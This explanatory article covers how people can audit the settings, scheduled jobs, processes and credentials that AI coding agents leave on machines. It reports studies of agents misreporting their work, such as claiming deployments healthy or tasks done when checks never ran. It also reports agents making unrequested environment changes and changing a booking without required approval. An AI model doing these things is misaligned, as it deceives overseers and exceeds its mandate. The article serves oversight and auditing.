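# How people can audit the settings, scripts and machines that AI coding agents leave behind

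## What does a coding agent set up besides the code it writes?

A coding agent is a language model that works in a loop, running commands, editing files and calling other software until it has finished a programming task. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Cursor. An engineer describes the result they want in ordinary language, and the agent reads the project, changes it and runs the tests. A person then usually checks the work by reading the diff, which lists the lines the agent added to or removed from the project's files.

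The diff covers only part of what the agent did. The *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, reports that in 2026 these tools run shell commands, install packages, use the network and push branches of code. Many developers let them do this with the developer's full permissions and without confirming each step. Any of these actions can leave something on a machine that keeps affecting it after the agent has stopped. A machine's environment state consists of its settings, files, running programs, scheduled jobs, accounts and permissions. Auditing that state means establishing from evidence what is there and how it got there.

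### From a request to a running command

The model only produces text. The program around it, called the harness, turns some of that text into action. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in OpenAI's Codex. The harness sends the model the user's request and a description of the available tools. The model replies with either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as running `ls`. The harness runs any command the model requests, adds the output to the conversation and queries the model again. This repeats until the model replies with a final message. Anthropic's documentation for the *Bash tool*, which Claude uses to issue shell commands, likewise states that "Claude doesn't run commands itself."

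UT Austin's *Coding agent fundamentals*, a set of lecture slides from 2026, adds a third layer, the operating system or online service that carries out the action. The model picks a command such as `pytest -q`, which runs a project's tests, but nothing on the disk changes until the harness acts. The harness checks the command against its policy and passes it to the operating system, which runs it.

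This arrangement helps an auditor because the agent's commands pass through one program, the harness, which can log them. But the text of a command may reveal little about its effect. If an agent runs `./setup.sh`, for example, the harness has only that short line to log, however much the script does. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) reproduces one harness's description of the shell tool, written for its model. According to that description, the tool does not track which files a command touched, its side effects are "anything the command does", and the model should run `git status` afterwards. That helps with files inside the project but not with settings elsewhere on the machine.

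One request also tends to produce many commands. In a small classroom example from the UT Austin slides, a two-sentence prompt to Codex starts six child processes: a text search, two test runs, a diff, a style check and a type check. Bolin writes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before it hands control back to the user. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real users' sessions, more than 45% of all tool calls were shell commands, mostly file and git operations. In 48% of the Claude Code sessions, the agent also delegated at least one task to a subagent, a separate agent with its own conversation. The main agent receives only the subagent's final result, according to Anthropic's reference page for Claude Code's tools. An engineer who asks the main agent what it did can therefore get an answer that omits the subagent's commands.

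Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* says that Claude Code can run any command the user could. Permission rules can limit this, as can sandboxes, which confine a program to certain files and network addresses.

### What stays on the machine

An environment variable is a named text value, such as a database address or an access key, that a program receives from the program that started it. How long a variable lasts depends on the harness. Claude Code runs each shell command in a separate process, so a variable the agent sets in one command is gone by the next. An application built on Anthropic's Bash tool keeps a single shell running, so the variable persists between commands.

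To make a value outlast the session, the agent has to save it, often in a shell startup file such as `~/.zshrc` or `~/.bashrc`. The command-line shell runs this script when it opens. Claude Code also runs it and applies its aliases (command shortcuts), functions and shell options to the agent's commands, so an alias added in one agent run can change what a command does in the next run and in the engineer's own terminal.

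Installed packages are pieces of other people's software that a program needs to run. Projects usually declare them in a file, but the file can be incomplete. In *AI-Generated Code Is Not Reproducible (Yet)*, Vangala, Adibifar and colleagues (2025) had Claude Code, Codex and Gemini generate 300 projects, and found that the projects used on average 13.5 times as many packages at run time as they declared. Some of that gap is normal, since one package commonly brings in others, but a person who reads only the file still sees a small fraction of the packages in use.

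A background process is a program that keeps running after the command that started it has returned. Developers often want one, such as a local web server for previewing a site. Claude Code can start a background process, and it also moves most commands to the background when they exceed their time limit, two minutes by default. The process can continue after the agent's final message. Anthropic caps how long background commands can run in unattended sessions, generally at 30 minutes unless the agent requests longer. Sessions that a person runs from a terminal have no cap.

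A scheduled job is a command that the operating system or a cloud service will run later, once or repeatedly. The traditional tool on Linux is cron, which keeps a table of commands and times. Agent products now have their own schedulers. According to Anthropic's guide to scheduled tasks, local tasks run only while the app is open and the computer is awake, while cloud tasks run even when the computer is off. Anthropic's instructions for creating a cloud task, called a "routine", describe it as a full agent session that can run shell commands and never pauses for approval. A routine stores a prompt instead of the fixed command in a cron entry, so the model may carry it out differently each time.

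Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens that prove to a machine or service who is requesting access. An agent may create new ones or copy existing ones to another computer. It may also use the engineer's login, and the machine it connects to then records the engineer's name.

A remote machine is any computer the agent reaches over a network, usually through SSH, the standard program for logging in to another computer. It can have its own startup files, packages, processes and jobs. Cloud resources are virtual machines, storage, databases and other services that a team rents from a provider, and they persist until someone deletes them. Claude Code's undo function takes snapshots of files before the agent edits them, but Anthropic warns that it cannot undo actions on databases, deployments and other remote systems.

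A code repository is a project's files together with the history of changes that people and agents have committed to it. Git, the program that keeps this history, skips files that the team tells it to ignore, such as the `.env` files that hold variables and passwords. When Atomic Object, a software consultancy, gave each of several agents a fresh checkout of the same project, the new copies had no `.env` files or build output. The agents also competed for the machine's network ports, which a checkout can't duplicate, so two of them could not start the same database at once.

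| Kind of state | What a repository normally holds |
|---|---|
| Environment variables | Sometimes the names, in an example file; rarely the values |
| Shell startup files | Nothing, since they sit in the user's home directory |
| Installed packages | The declared list, often with versions |
| Background processes | At most the script that starts them |
| Scheduled jobs | Jobs that the code-hosting service runs from a file in the project; no cron entries |
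| Credentials | Nothing, if the team is careful |
| Remote machines | Nothing, unless the team keeps its setup scripts there |
| Cloud resources | A declaration, if the team describes its infrastructure in files |

Agents make changes of this sort even when the task gives them little reason to. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to run or test a single function in a real project. A language model then read the logs and flagged unnecessary changes to the environment, such as installing packages or altering system configuration. It flagged 28% of runs for Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5, and 53% for OpenHands, an open-source agent, with Gemini 2.5 Flash. With the same Gemini model, the rate was 11% in the smolagents harness and 5% in Agno, but Agno failed at nearly every task, so its low rate isn't a reason to prefer it. The language model's judgments matched those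 of human annotators in 92.5% of a sample of 200. These models are now old and the percentages will have changed, but the finding that rates vary widely between harnesses will probably hold up better.

### A dataset that refreshes every night

Suppose an engineer asks an agent to refresh a dataset every night. On the engineer's laptop, the agent writes a script, `refresh.sh`, that fetches new files and rebuilds the dataset. The files come from a cloud machine the team rents, so the agent logs in there and starts a helper process that gathers them during the day. It adds a variable with that machine's address to the laptop's shell startup file, `~/.zshrc`, so that the engineer can run the script by hand. Then it logs in to the build server, the shared computer that compiles and tests the team's code, and adds a cron entry that runs the script at 2 a.m. The entry includes its own copy of the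 address because the build server doesn't read the laptop's startup file.

The agent reports that the refresh is in place and opens a pull request, a proposal to merge its code change into the project. The pull request contains `refresh.sh`. A reviewer can judge whether the script is sound and can see the name of the variable it uses, but would not see:

- the line in the laptop's startup file, or the value it sets
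- the cron entry on the build server, its hour, and the user account under which it runs
- the helper process, or the fact that the script has nothing to fetch without it
- the login with which the agent reached the other two machines
- any packages that the agent installed along the way

*AgentLogs* (2026), which presents a large collection of agent sessions from GitHub, points out that the finished result does not show which commands the agent ran. OWASP warns that reviewers miss even edits that are visible in the diff when they concentrate on the change they requested, and calls this the most common failure in reviewing agents' work.

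Real setups look much like this one, and some go further. In *Claude Code Off the Laptop*, the blogger k4therin2 wanted to turn an old Windows gaming computer into a home server. k4therin2 enabled SSH on it, gave its network address to Claude Code, which was already running on a MacBook, and watched the agent shrink the Windows partition on the gaming computer's disk. This was far more drastic than adding a cron entry, and a diff of a project on the MacBook would not show it.

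This is one hobbyist with two computers and no nightly job, but scheduled jobs are just as ordinary. *50 days with openclaw*, an account of using the OpenClaw agent, describes one job that updates the agent's software at 4 a.m. and restarts part of it, and another that makes backups. The author calls them "Two cron jobs that I never think about". Anthropic's *Introducing routines in Claude Code*, which announced the company's cloud scheduler, says developers had until then managed cron jobs and infrastructure themselves.

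### Four questions for an audit

An auditor of the nightly refresh has to find out what exists now, what created it, who gave the instruction, and whether anyone can remove it safely.

People have to check the machines to find out what exists now, because the agent's account of its work can't establish that. In *Cloud Agent running for >1 hour just disappeared*, a user called durden complained on Cursor's support forum that a cloud agent's machine had vanished mid-task. Cursor replied that it had rebuilt the machine and restored the conversation, but that running processes and uncommitted files had not carried over. The restored conversation therefore described processes that were no longer there. Processes also sometimes keep running when nobody has the conversation.

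It is harder to tell whether a person or an agent created something, because a cron entry looks the same either way. In the example, the agent used the engineer's login throughout, so the files and jobs it created are recorded as the engineer's.

An agent's instructions may cover some of what it sets up more clearly than the rest. The engineer asked for a nightly refresh, which plainly covers the cron entry. Nobody asked for a helper process, and it is debatable whether the request implied permission for one. Instructions can also become outdated. *The Recurring Task Your Agent Scheduled With Nobody To Inherit* (2026) describes a hypothetical user who asks an agent for a weekly reminder to check a software integration. Six months later the user has changed teams and the integration is obsolete, but the cron entry still runs, using an access key that no longer works and targeting a chat channel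 the company has archived. The user did ask for this job, but perhaps nobody now on the team knows that.

Safe removal depends on how the pieces connect. If someone deletes only the cron entry, the helper keeps gathering files for a script that no longer runs. If they stop only the helper, the script still runs at two o'clock but has nothing to fetch. The variable in the startup file seems safe to delete, unless the engineer has since written something else that reads it.

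## What do the records kept by default show, and what do they leave out?

Suppose the engineer who asked for the nightly refresh leaves the team, and a month later a colleague wants to know why a script runs on the build server at 2 a.m. The colleague has to start with the existing records. Git holds the code change and its history. The agent wrote a summary when it finished. The harness kept a transcript of the instructions, the model's output, and each command with its result. It may also have sent event logs (telemetry) to a monitoring system. If the agent ran on a code-hosting service such as GitHub, the service has a session log too.

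| Record | Who writes it | Where it is | How long it lasts | Audit questions it helps with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code change and history | Git, when someone commits | The repository and its copies | As long as the repository, unless someone rewrites the history | What exists and what created it, for code only |
| Closing summary | The model | The transcript, often also the pull request | As long as either of those | None reliably; it suggests where to look |
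| Transcript | The harness | The user's computer, sometimes also a cloud service | Until the user or the product deletes it | What created something, on whose instruction, and partly how to remove it |
| Telemetry | The harness | A log system the organisation chooses | As long as that system keeps it | What created something, and on whose instruction |
| Hosted session log | The hosting service | The service's own site | As long as the service keeps it | The same, for agents that run on the service |

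Telemetry only just belongs in this list, since an administrator usually has to say where it should go.

### The code change and its history

A Git commit contains the changed lines, a message, a time and an author's name. The colleague can therefore read every committed version of `refresh.sh` and see when each one was committed. The author's name is less reliable. Git takes it from the machine's settings, so an agent on the engineer's laptop may well commit under the engineer's name.

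GitHub has largely fixed this for Copilot, its cloud agent. According to GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026), each commit names Copilot as the author and the person who assigned the task as co-author. In April, GitHub's *Copilot cloud agent signs its commits* (2026) announced that the agent now also signs its commits. The signature lets anyone confirm that the agent made the commit and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the commit message is accurate. Cron entries have no author field, so they can't be attributed or signed this way.

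Git also has no field for why a line changed. *TraceCoder* (Alssadi, Syed and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that stores the reason. One model writes a program, and the same model or another writes tests for it. When a test fails, the coding model returns a revised file and an explanation. TraceCoder then compares the two versions of the file and attaches the failed test, the failure message and the explanation to each snippet that changed. The failure message comes from the test run, so it doesn't depend on the model's explanation.

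In trials on 30 small tasks, an average of 30% of snippets carried such a record. Some of the tests expected the wrong answer, so the reason stored for a line can come from a faulty test. All the programs were single Python files, and the database holds nothing about the machine they ran on. TraceCoder could help explain a line of `refresh.sh`, but it would have no entry for the cron job that runs the script.

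### The agent's closing summary

The summary is the quickest record to read and covers the whole task, including work on other machines, but it's only the model's own account.

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) checked each claim in 435 agent reports against the conversation and tool records that came before it. The reports came from real sessions in the SWE-chat collection, one per session. In 162 reports (37%), at least one claim contradicted the records or went further than they supported. Some of the unsupported claims may have been true, so the share of reports with a false claim is probably lower.

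The same researchers sorted 339 claims that agents admitted were inaccurate or unsupported after users challenged them. Of these, 69% overstated what the work had achieved, and only 4% misstated which actions the agent had taken or when. The errors that users catch may not be typical, but these suggest that an agent's summary is more reliable about what the agent did than about the state it left behind.

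In one of their cases, an agent's summary could easily have misled an auditor about what was running. The agent pushed a fix and reported that production was "deployed and healthy". The health check was real, but it was for an older commit. Later checks found the old process still running and the new build not yet started.

*AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build and modify other agents, found nine final reports that the transcripts or delivered files contradicted. In all nine, the agent claimed completion, and in several it vouched for code that had never run in its final form. The records contradicted none of the 21 reports in which the agent admitted partial completion or failure. The numbers are small, but it seems reasonable to believe an agent that reports failure and to check one that reports success.

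Other tests have found less misreporting. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) gave 14 configurations, including Claude Code and Codex, small repositories with a shortcut that would look like finished work. In 12 runs, most configurations never both took the shortcut and reported the job as done; Codex and Gemini CLI did so twice. This is consistent with the 37% figure because the assays count one specific kind of misreport on a short task, while Yang and colleagues count any overclaim in real sessions, where an agent has far more chances to make mistakes.

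An agent can also be wrong even when it accurately reports the information it was given. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a case in which an earlier attempt had made no changes, and the agent's "done" was "true about its context and false about the repository". It concludes that confirmation should come from the system that owns the state. For the nightly refresh, that system is the build server, where the cron table shows whether the entry exists.

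Software can do some of the checking. Yang and colleagues built a detector that compares an agent's report with the transcript. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of its alarms were correct. But it will miss anything that the transcript also leaves out.

### The transcript

The harness writes the transcript during the run, so the list of commands doesn't depend on what the model reports afterward. For the nightly refresh, the transcript would contain the engineer's request, the text of `refresh.sh`, the edit to `~/.zshrc`, the logins to the other two machines and the command that installed the cron entry. No other record on the laptop is likely to cover all of this in as much detail.

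It also helps with removal, because the colleague can see that the cron entry, the helper process and the variable all came from one request. But it can't show whether anything written since then depends on them.

Finding the file is usually easy if the computer still exists. *Blacklight* (Kramer, 2026), which describes a security toolkit that locates agents' files, lists where each product kept them as of July 2026. Codex has `sessions` and `archived_sessions` folders under `~/.codex`, Claude Code has `sessions` and `projects` folders under `~/.claude`, and Cursor keeps chat databases under `~/.cursor/chats`. The user's ordinary permissions are often enough to open these files. An agent running with the same permissions could probably change or delete its own transcript, so protecting logs from alteration needs separate measures. If the company wiped the departed engineer's laptop, a transcript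 stored only there is gone.

Some products keep a second copy of session data. Copilot in the VS Code editor, for example, can store it both on the user's machine and on GitHub.com. VS Code's *Save, sync, and query session history* says that turning synchronisation off leaves the earlier copies in place, but that users can exclude particular repositories from synchronisation. Users can also permanently delete a session from both places, according to VS Code's *Sync Copilot sessions to GitHub*. The colleague therefore can't conclude from a missing session that no agent was involved.

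Khan and Kumar K S (2026), in *Soei*, examined how much someone can establish from surviving transcripts. They used 45 Copilot sessions from one developer's workstation at Intel, with 20,577 tool executions between April and October 2026. They split the sessions into episodes, each running from one human prompt to the next. For the 893 episodes in which the agent edited code, they looked at whether it ran any check after its last edit. Checks included compiling the code, running a test, running the changed script and opening the page in a browser.

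A set of rules labelled 25.1% of these episodes "unverified". The first author then inspected random samples by hand and found that 25 of 30 "unverified" labels were correct, as were 29 of 30 "verified" ones. The corrected estimate counts the "unverified" labels that were right and adds the "verified" labels that were wrong:

0.251 × 0.833 + 0.749 × 0.033 ≈ 0.234

About 23.4% of the episodes ended without a check (95% confidence interval 17.1% to 35.7%). The share was higher for the agent's own to-do lists. Of 322 items that it marked complete after editing files, 186 (57.8%) had no check between the edits and the mark.

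This is a pilot with one developer and one product, and the person who checked the labels had also developed the rules. The rules count even a failed test as "verified", because they detect that a check ran but not whether it passed. The developer may also have tested things by hand, which the rules would miss because no transcript would contain it.

The estimate changed considerably as the rules improved. The first version labelled 42.1% of episodes unverified, largely because it missed informal checks. Formal tests made up only 4.5% of the checks that the final version found. The final version still counted copying a script to another computer as running it, an error that is relevant to work on several machines.

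The pilot turned up other problems for an auditor:

- Of 3,548 requests to edit a file, 40 never succeeded. A list of changes compiled from the requests alone would include edits that never happened.
- When one session read a file that another had written, the median gap was 8.8 days. The most recent transcript may not be the one that explains a file.
- In 16 of the 45 sessions, the transcript contained strings that looked like credentials. A company has good reason to restrict who can read such files, and perhaps to delete them early.

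### What happens after the command returns

The largest gap in a transcript would remain even if nobody lost it, edited it or misread it. It's easiest to see by following the cron job:

1. The agent logs in to the build server and runs a command that adds the cron entry. The harness writes the command and its output to the transcript. The output is probably empty, because installing a cron table normally prints nothing when it works.
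2. The agent writes its summary and the engineer closes the session. The harness adds nothing more to the transcript.
3. At 2 a.m., the cron program on the build server reads its table and starts `refresh.sh`. The harness was only ever on the laptop and has no part in this.
4. The script fetches files and rebuilds the dataset. Its output goes to a log file or to local mail, depending on how someone set up the server, and may go nowhere. If the fetch fails, the error doesn't reach the transcript.
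5. Two weeks later, somebody edits the script on the server. The transcript still contains the old text.

The transcript includes the command that set up the script, but none of the script's later runs. By the time the colleague looks, the script may have run thirty times and may have deleted files, filled a disk or done nothing.

The record of the helper process becomes incomplete while the agent is still working. The command that starts the helper returns at once, so its recorded result may be only a process number. The transcript contains nothing more about what the helper does unless the agent later checks, for example by printing the helper's log, which shows its state at that moment.

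A transcript is still very useful for working out where to look. The colleague can use it to find out which server to log in to, which account to look under and what to search for, but then has to get the rest from the server. Separate operating system logging can cover programs that start after the session, whoever or whatever started them, but most teams would have to set it up.

### Telemetry from the agent product

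A company can have the harness send its events elsewhere instead of leaving everything on laptops. OpenAI (2026), in *Running Codex safely at OpenAI*, describes how it does this with its own coding agent. Codex can export events in OpenTelemetry, a widely used log format. They include:

- users' prompts
- decisions to approve or refuse an action
- the results of tool calls
- the use of MCP servers, which connect an agent to outside tools
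- network requests that Codex's proxy allowed or blocked

An administrator sets the destination for the logs in a configuration file, and OpenAI's example file also turns on prompt logging. Customers on the Enterprise and Edu plans can also get activity logs through OpenAI's compliance platform. OpenAI requires its staff to log in to Codex through the company's own workspace, which helps link each run to a person.

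The security team uses these logs alongside ordinary security logs, which OpenAI says show that a process started or a file changed, but not why. When security software on an employee's computer raises an alert because Codex did something unusual, a separate AI agent looks up the original request, tool calls, approvals and network decisions, and gives its analysis to the human team. OpenAI gives no figures on how often the analysis is right.

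OpenAI keeps both kinds of log, which seems significant. Codex's events explain actions that the endpoint software has noticed, and OpenAI does not present them as a replacement for that software. For the nightly refresh, exporting the telemetry would solve the problem of the wiped laptop, because the events would already be stored elsewhere. It would do little to show what happens at 2 a.m., because the events come from Codex, and the cron job runs on the build server without Codex or its proxy.

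### Session logs on GitHub

GitHub's Copilot agent works on its own temporary machine. According to GitHub's *Manage and track agents*, the session log shows the agent's reasoning and the tools it used to make and test its changes.

In March 2026, GitHub's *More visibility into Copilot coding agent sessions* (2026) announced that the session log would show the steps that prepare the machine, including the output of any setup steps the team has defined. Setup steps can install packages and change configuration before the agent runs its first command, so a log that started with the agent would miss them. The log now also shows the work of subagents, which is collapsed by default, but a reader can expand it to see the full output.

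The second addition, a day later, was a line in each commit message labelled `Agent-Logs-Url`, with what GitHub calls a permanent link to the session log. A reviewer who wonders about a line of code can find its commit, follow the link and read what the agent was doing at the time. This is about the best attribution in any of the default records, but it only works from a commit. Someone who finds a strange cron entry on a server has no commit message linking it to a session.

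Enterprises can also collect the logs themselves. GitHub's *Copilot agent session streaming is now in public preview* (2026) describes a feature, announced in July, that automatically sends session data to a company's own log system. Companies can instead request the data through GitHub's programming interface, but it covers only the last 48 hours, so they have to make a request at least every two days to avoid gaps in their archive.

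When GitHub discards the temporary machine, any startup files and background processes on it disappear, so nobody has to look for them later. But any changes the agent made to an outside database or cloud service remain.

### How often does a run that looks finished leave the wrong state?

All the records described so far come from the agent, its harness or the service that hosts it. The largest measurement of what an auditor misses by relying on such evidence comes from a study of office work, *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026). Microsoft's *The check that catches agent failures can also train them* summarises the study for a general audience.

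In its 507 tasks, an agent handles requests about shop orders, hotel bookings, car insurance and internal staff support, rather than coding. A simulated user answers the agent's questions, and the agent uses tools to change records in a database. When the run ends, a program compares the database with the one correct end state for that task. The agent can reach that state by any steps, but it fails if any change is wrong, missing or extra. For 30 of the tasks, a model also checks something in the agent's reply.

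The researchers then asked how many failures would have looked like successes to someone who skipped the database comparison. They ran each of 12 models 20 times per task, and 79,853 of the 121,680 trials failed.

| Signs of success | Share of failed trials that had them |
|---|---|
| The agent ended with a completion marker and no open question | 84.86% |
| It had also called a tool that changes data | 80.88% |
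| The last tool result also contained no explicit error | 67.24% |

So about two in three failures passed all three checks. In 43% of the failures, the database contained a change that the task didn't call for, and in 25% a required change was missing. The paper also reports that 98.95% of the failures left a database that differed from the correct one. That high percentage is less surprising because the database comparison decided nearly all of the verdicts.

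The 67% is the share of failed runs that looked finished. To work out the chance that a finished-looking run has failed, one would also need to know how many successful runs showed the same signs.

The signs are also crude, covering only the last message, the last tool result and whether the agent changed anything. Li and colleagues separately classified the failures by applying fixed rules to the full traces. On average across the models, in about 80% of failures the agent had met an error, an unmet precondition or an empty search result and had not recovered from it. Someone reading the whole transcript carefully could often have noticed this. The study is therefore strong evidence against checking only the end of a run, but weaker evidence against relying on transcripts.

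Microsoft gives two examples of errors by hotel-booking agents. In one, an agent told a traveller that it had added a request for a quiet room, but the field in the booking was empty. An auditor can see this by looking at the booking. In the other, a model changed a $1,450 booking from a suite to a cheaper room in 15 of 20 attempts, although the hotel's policy required a manager's approval first. The agent correctly told the traveller that it had made the change, so an auditor needs the policy as well as the booking to find the fault.

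It's unclear how well the percentages carry over to coding agents. A program can check these tasks because somebody wrote down the one correct end state for each in advance, but nobody wrote down what the build server's cron table should contain for the nightly refresh. Coding agents can still fail in the same way. If the agent schedules the refresh for 2 p.m. instead of 2 a.m., cron accepts the command without an error and the agent reports that the refresh is in place. The colleague could find the mistake by reading the cron table, but only if they knew which hour the engineer had wanted.

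## How can a person inspect environment variables and configuration?

The colleague who inherited the nightly refresh can read the build server's cron table with one command. Finding out which settings a program runs with is harder. `refresh.sh` may receive different values for the same variable depending on whether cron, the engineer or an agent runs it, and no single command lists them all.

### How a program gets its variables

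On Linux, a program's environment is a list of text strings, by convention in the form `name=value`. A new process receives a copy of its parent's list, according to the Linux man-pages' *environ(7)*. Later changes in one process therefore don't reach the other. If someone edits a startup file, a terminal opened afterward has the new value, but a server process that was already running still has the old one.

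Linux exposes each running process's environment as a file, `/proc/PID/environ`, where PID is the process number. For process 4127, the command is:

`cat /proc/4127/environ | tr '\000' '\n'`

The second half puts each entry on its own line. The Linux man-pages' *proc_pid_environ(5)* (2026) confirms that the file contains the environment the program started with and doesn't reflect changes the program later makes to its variables. A program can also make the file refer to a different part of its memory, so the contents prove little about a program written to mislead.

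The kernel checks permissions before opening the file. Users can normally read the file for their own processes, and an administrator can read it for everyone's. The colleague could therefore inspect the helper process on the cloud machine. They could not inspect `refresh.sh` this way at noon, because a process's file exists only as long as the process does. For a short job, it's easier to add a line to the script that logs the few non-secret values the script depends on.

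If someone exports a variable in a shell that is already running, the shell's own file won't include it, but an auditor can find it in the file of any command the shell starts afterwards.

A variable removed from one process's environment may still be readable in another's. Microsoft (2026) found that Claude Code's GitHub integration could remove credentials from the environment of the shell commands it started, but the credentials stayed readable in the agent's own starting environment.

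### Variables inside an agent's session

This copying is why a variable that Claude Code sets in one command is gone by the next. `export` changes only one shell's copy, and the next shell gets its variables from Claude Code, which never had the new one. Anthropic's *Tools reference* gives two ways to make a variable persist. The user can name a script in `CLAUDE_ENV_FILE` before starting Claude Code, or use a hook that runs when a session begins.

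The same `export` line can have different effects in different sessions. In a Claude Code session, `export DATA_HOST=10.0.0.12` affects only the command it is part of, but with Anthropic's Bash tool it affects every later command until the application restarts the shell. If the agent appended the line to `~/.zshrc`, it affects every terminal opened since, and the programs started from those terminals. An auditor with limited time should search transcripts for writes to startup files before looking at individual `export` commands.

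Codex can also withhold variables from the commands it runs, under a policy described in OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration*. An administrator can start from an empty or trimmed set of variables and then include or exclude names by pattern. An automatic filter can also drop variables with KEY, SECRET or TOKEN in their names. If an engineer asks Codex to list the environment, the list will show the variables that Codex's commands receive, which may be fewer than those in the engineer's own terminal.

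### Where a value can come from

| Place | What receives the value | How to inspect it |
|---|---|---|
| `/etc/environment`, `/etc/profile` | Login sessions of all users | Read the files |
| `~/.zshrc`, `~/.bashrc` | Shells that one user opens, and programs started from them | Read the files |
| `.env` file | Only programs that load it | Read the file, then find out what loads it |
| Service definition | One long-running service | `systemctl cat` and the service's name, on most Linux systems |
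| Cron table | Jobs in that table | `crontab -l`, as the right user |
| Container image | Containers started from the image, unless someone overrides the value | `docker image inspect` |
| Build-system settings | Jobs that the build service runs | The workflow file and the service's settings page |
| Cloud secret store | Programs that fetch the secret, or that the platform gives it to | The store's list of names, versions and accesses |
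| Agent settings file | The agent and the commands it runs | Read the project's file and the one in the home directory |

A person or agent can also put the setting in front of a single command, as in `DATA_HOST=10.0.0.12 ./refresh.sh`. The value applies only to that run and isn't saved in any of these places, although the transcript or shell history may contain the command.

### When two places disagree

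When a variable is set in several places, a program usually uses the value set last before it reads the variable. Which value is set last depends on how the program started, so no order of precedence applies everywhere. Libraries that load `.env` files often keep a variable's existing value, but many have an option to overwrite it.

According to Anthropic's *Environment variables*, when the shell and a Claude Code settings file both set a variable, Claude Code normally overwrites the value it inherited from the shell with the one in the file.

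Suppose the engineer's laptop runs Linux. The agent's line in `~/.zshrc` sets `DATA_HOST` to 10.0.0.12, the address of the current cloud machine. An old Claude Code settings file in the project still sets it to 10.0.0.7, the address of a machine the team has since deleted.

1. The engineer opens a terminal. The shell reads `~/.zshrc` and sets the variable to 10.0.0.12.
2. The engineer starts Claude Code, which receives a copy of that value.
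3. Claude Code reads its settings file and changes its own copy to 10.0.0.7.
4. The agent runs `refresh.sh`, which inherits 10.0.0.7 and can't fetch anything.

When the engineer runs the same script by hand, it works. A colleague trying to find out why would get these answers:

| Where the colleague looks | Value of `DATA_HOST` |
|---|---|
| `printenv DATA_HOST` in the terminal | 10.0.0.12 |
| `/proc/PID/environ` for Claude Code | 10.0.0.12 |
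| `/proc/PID/environ` for `refresh.sh`, when the agent runs it | 10.0.0.7 |

The middle row is the most misleading because Claude Code changed its copy after starting. The quickest way to get the right answer is to have the agent run `printenv DATA_HOST`.

Deleting the entry from the settings file appears to fail at first, because the running session keeps the old value until someone restarts Claude Code. Correcting the address in the file works sooner, because a running session picks up changed values when the file is saved.

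Even within Claude Code, the order of precedence varies. The `--model` option overrides the variable `ANTHROPIC_MODEL`, but the variable `CLAUDE_CODE_EFFORT_LEVEL` overrides the `--effort` option. Some values also mean the opposite of what they appear to mean. Setting `DISABLE_TELEMETRY` to 0 still disables telemetry, because Claude Code checks only whether the variable has a non-empty value.

Knostic, a security vendor, describes a real case of this confusion. A developer, Dor Munis, couldn't log in to Claude Code and got an error from a network proxy demanding a password, but a direct request to Anthropic's service from the same machine succeeded. Knostic attributes the error to Claude Code apparently loading the project's `.env` files without being asked. That would be consistent with what Munis saw, since a proxy setting in such a file would affect Claude Code but not the direct request.

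### Comparing declared and actual settings

Looking up variables one at a time works when the auditor already suspects one. To find unexpected changes, the auditor needs a baseline, a trusted description of what the settings should be. Call the declared settings D and the actual ones A. The drift between them has three parts:

- added = names(A) − names(D)
- missing = names(D) − names(A)
- changed = the names in both D and A for which D(name) ≠ A(name)

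Here is the comparison for the laptop in the nightly refresh, with A taken from a newly opened terminal:

| Variable | Declared (D) | Actual (A) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `DATA_DIR` | `/srv/data` | `/srv/data` | Match |
| `DATA_HOST` | Not declared | `10.0.0.12` | Added |
| `TZ` | `UTC` | Not set | Missing |
| `REFRESH_RETRIES` | `3` | `5` | Changed |
| `PATH` | `/usr/local/bin:/usr/bin` | `/home/sam/tools:/usr/local/bin:/usr/bin` | Changed |
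| `DATA_TOKEN` | Fingerprint `9f2c…` | Fingerprint `9f2c…` | Match |

The agent added `DATA_HOST`, and the script needs it, so adding it to D is probably right. `TZ` sets the time zone, and without it a manual run near midnight could put the wrong date on a file. `REFRESH_RETRIES` might be a sensible adjustment by the engineer or a leftover from an agent's debugging, and the comparison doesn't show which.

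The change to `PATH` could matter most, even though it looks routine. The shell searches the directories in `PATH` in order, so a program in `/home/sam/tools` will run in place of a system program with the same name. An unexpected `LD_PRELOAD` would be more worrying, because it can load extra code into other programs as they start.

Snapshots taken just before and just after an agent run narrow down when a change happened. They don't prove that the agent made it, because the engineer or an automatic update may have changed something during that time. The snapshots should include the startup and settings files, because a terminal that was already open won't reflect a line the agent has just added to `~/.zshrc`. Some variables, such as the current directory, change constantly, so the auditor needs a list of variables to ignore.

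The hardest part is getting D. Most projects have at best an example file that lists variable names without values. A team can create its first baseline by copying A, but that means approving everything already there, including whatever earlier agents left behind.

*The hidden variables in your agent eval* (Waldek Mastykarz, Microsoft, 2026) gives a reason to record more than environment variables. It reports running the same prompts on Linux and Windows with four models. For the same task, several models chose .NET on Windows and Python or Node.js on Linux. Another test of which cloud provider an agent preferred used a workspace belonging to a user named `azureuser`. The agent chose Azure, and the testers couldn't tell whether the name had influenced it. The article gives no figures for either effect. It recommends keeping a manifest with every test result that lists the operating system,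 the versions of the tools, model and harness, and the settings of the editor's code checker. Such a manifest would also provide most of the baseline for an audit, though it can't capture everything, since model providers may update a model without notice.

### Comparing secrets without displaying them

In the table above, `DATA_TOKEN` has a fingerprint in place of a value. A cryptographic hash function turns any text into a fixed-length string. The same input always gives the same string, and different inputs give different strings for all practical purposes. The engineer can run this command on each machine and compare the results without showing the token to anyone:

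`printf %s "$DATA_TOKEN" | sha256sum`

The `%s` matters because `echo` would normally add a line break, and the same token would then produce a different fingerprint.

Comparing secrets by their fingerprints, or hashes, is safe for a long random token but not for a guessable password. Anyone who obtains a password's fingerprint can hash millions of likely passwords until one matches. A keyed hash, which mixes a random audit key into the calculation, prevents this as long as the audit key stays secret. Every machine in the comparison has to use the same audit key.

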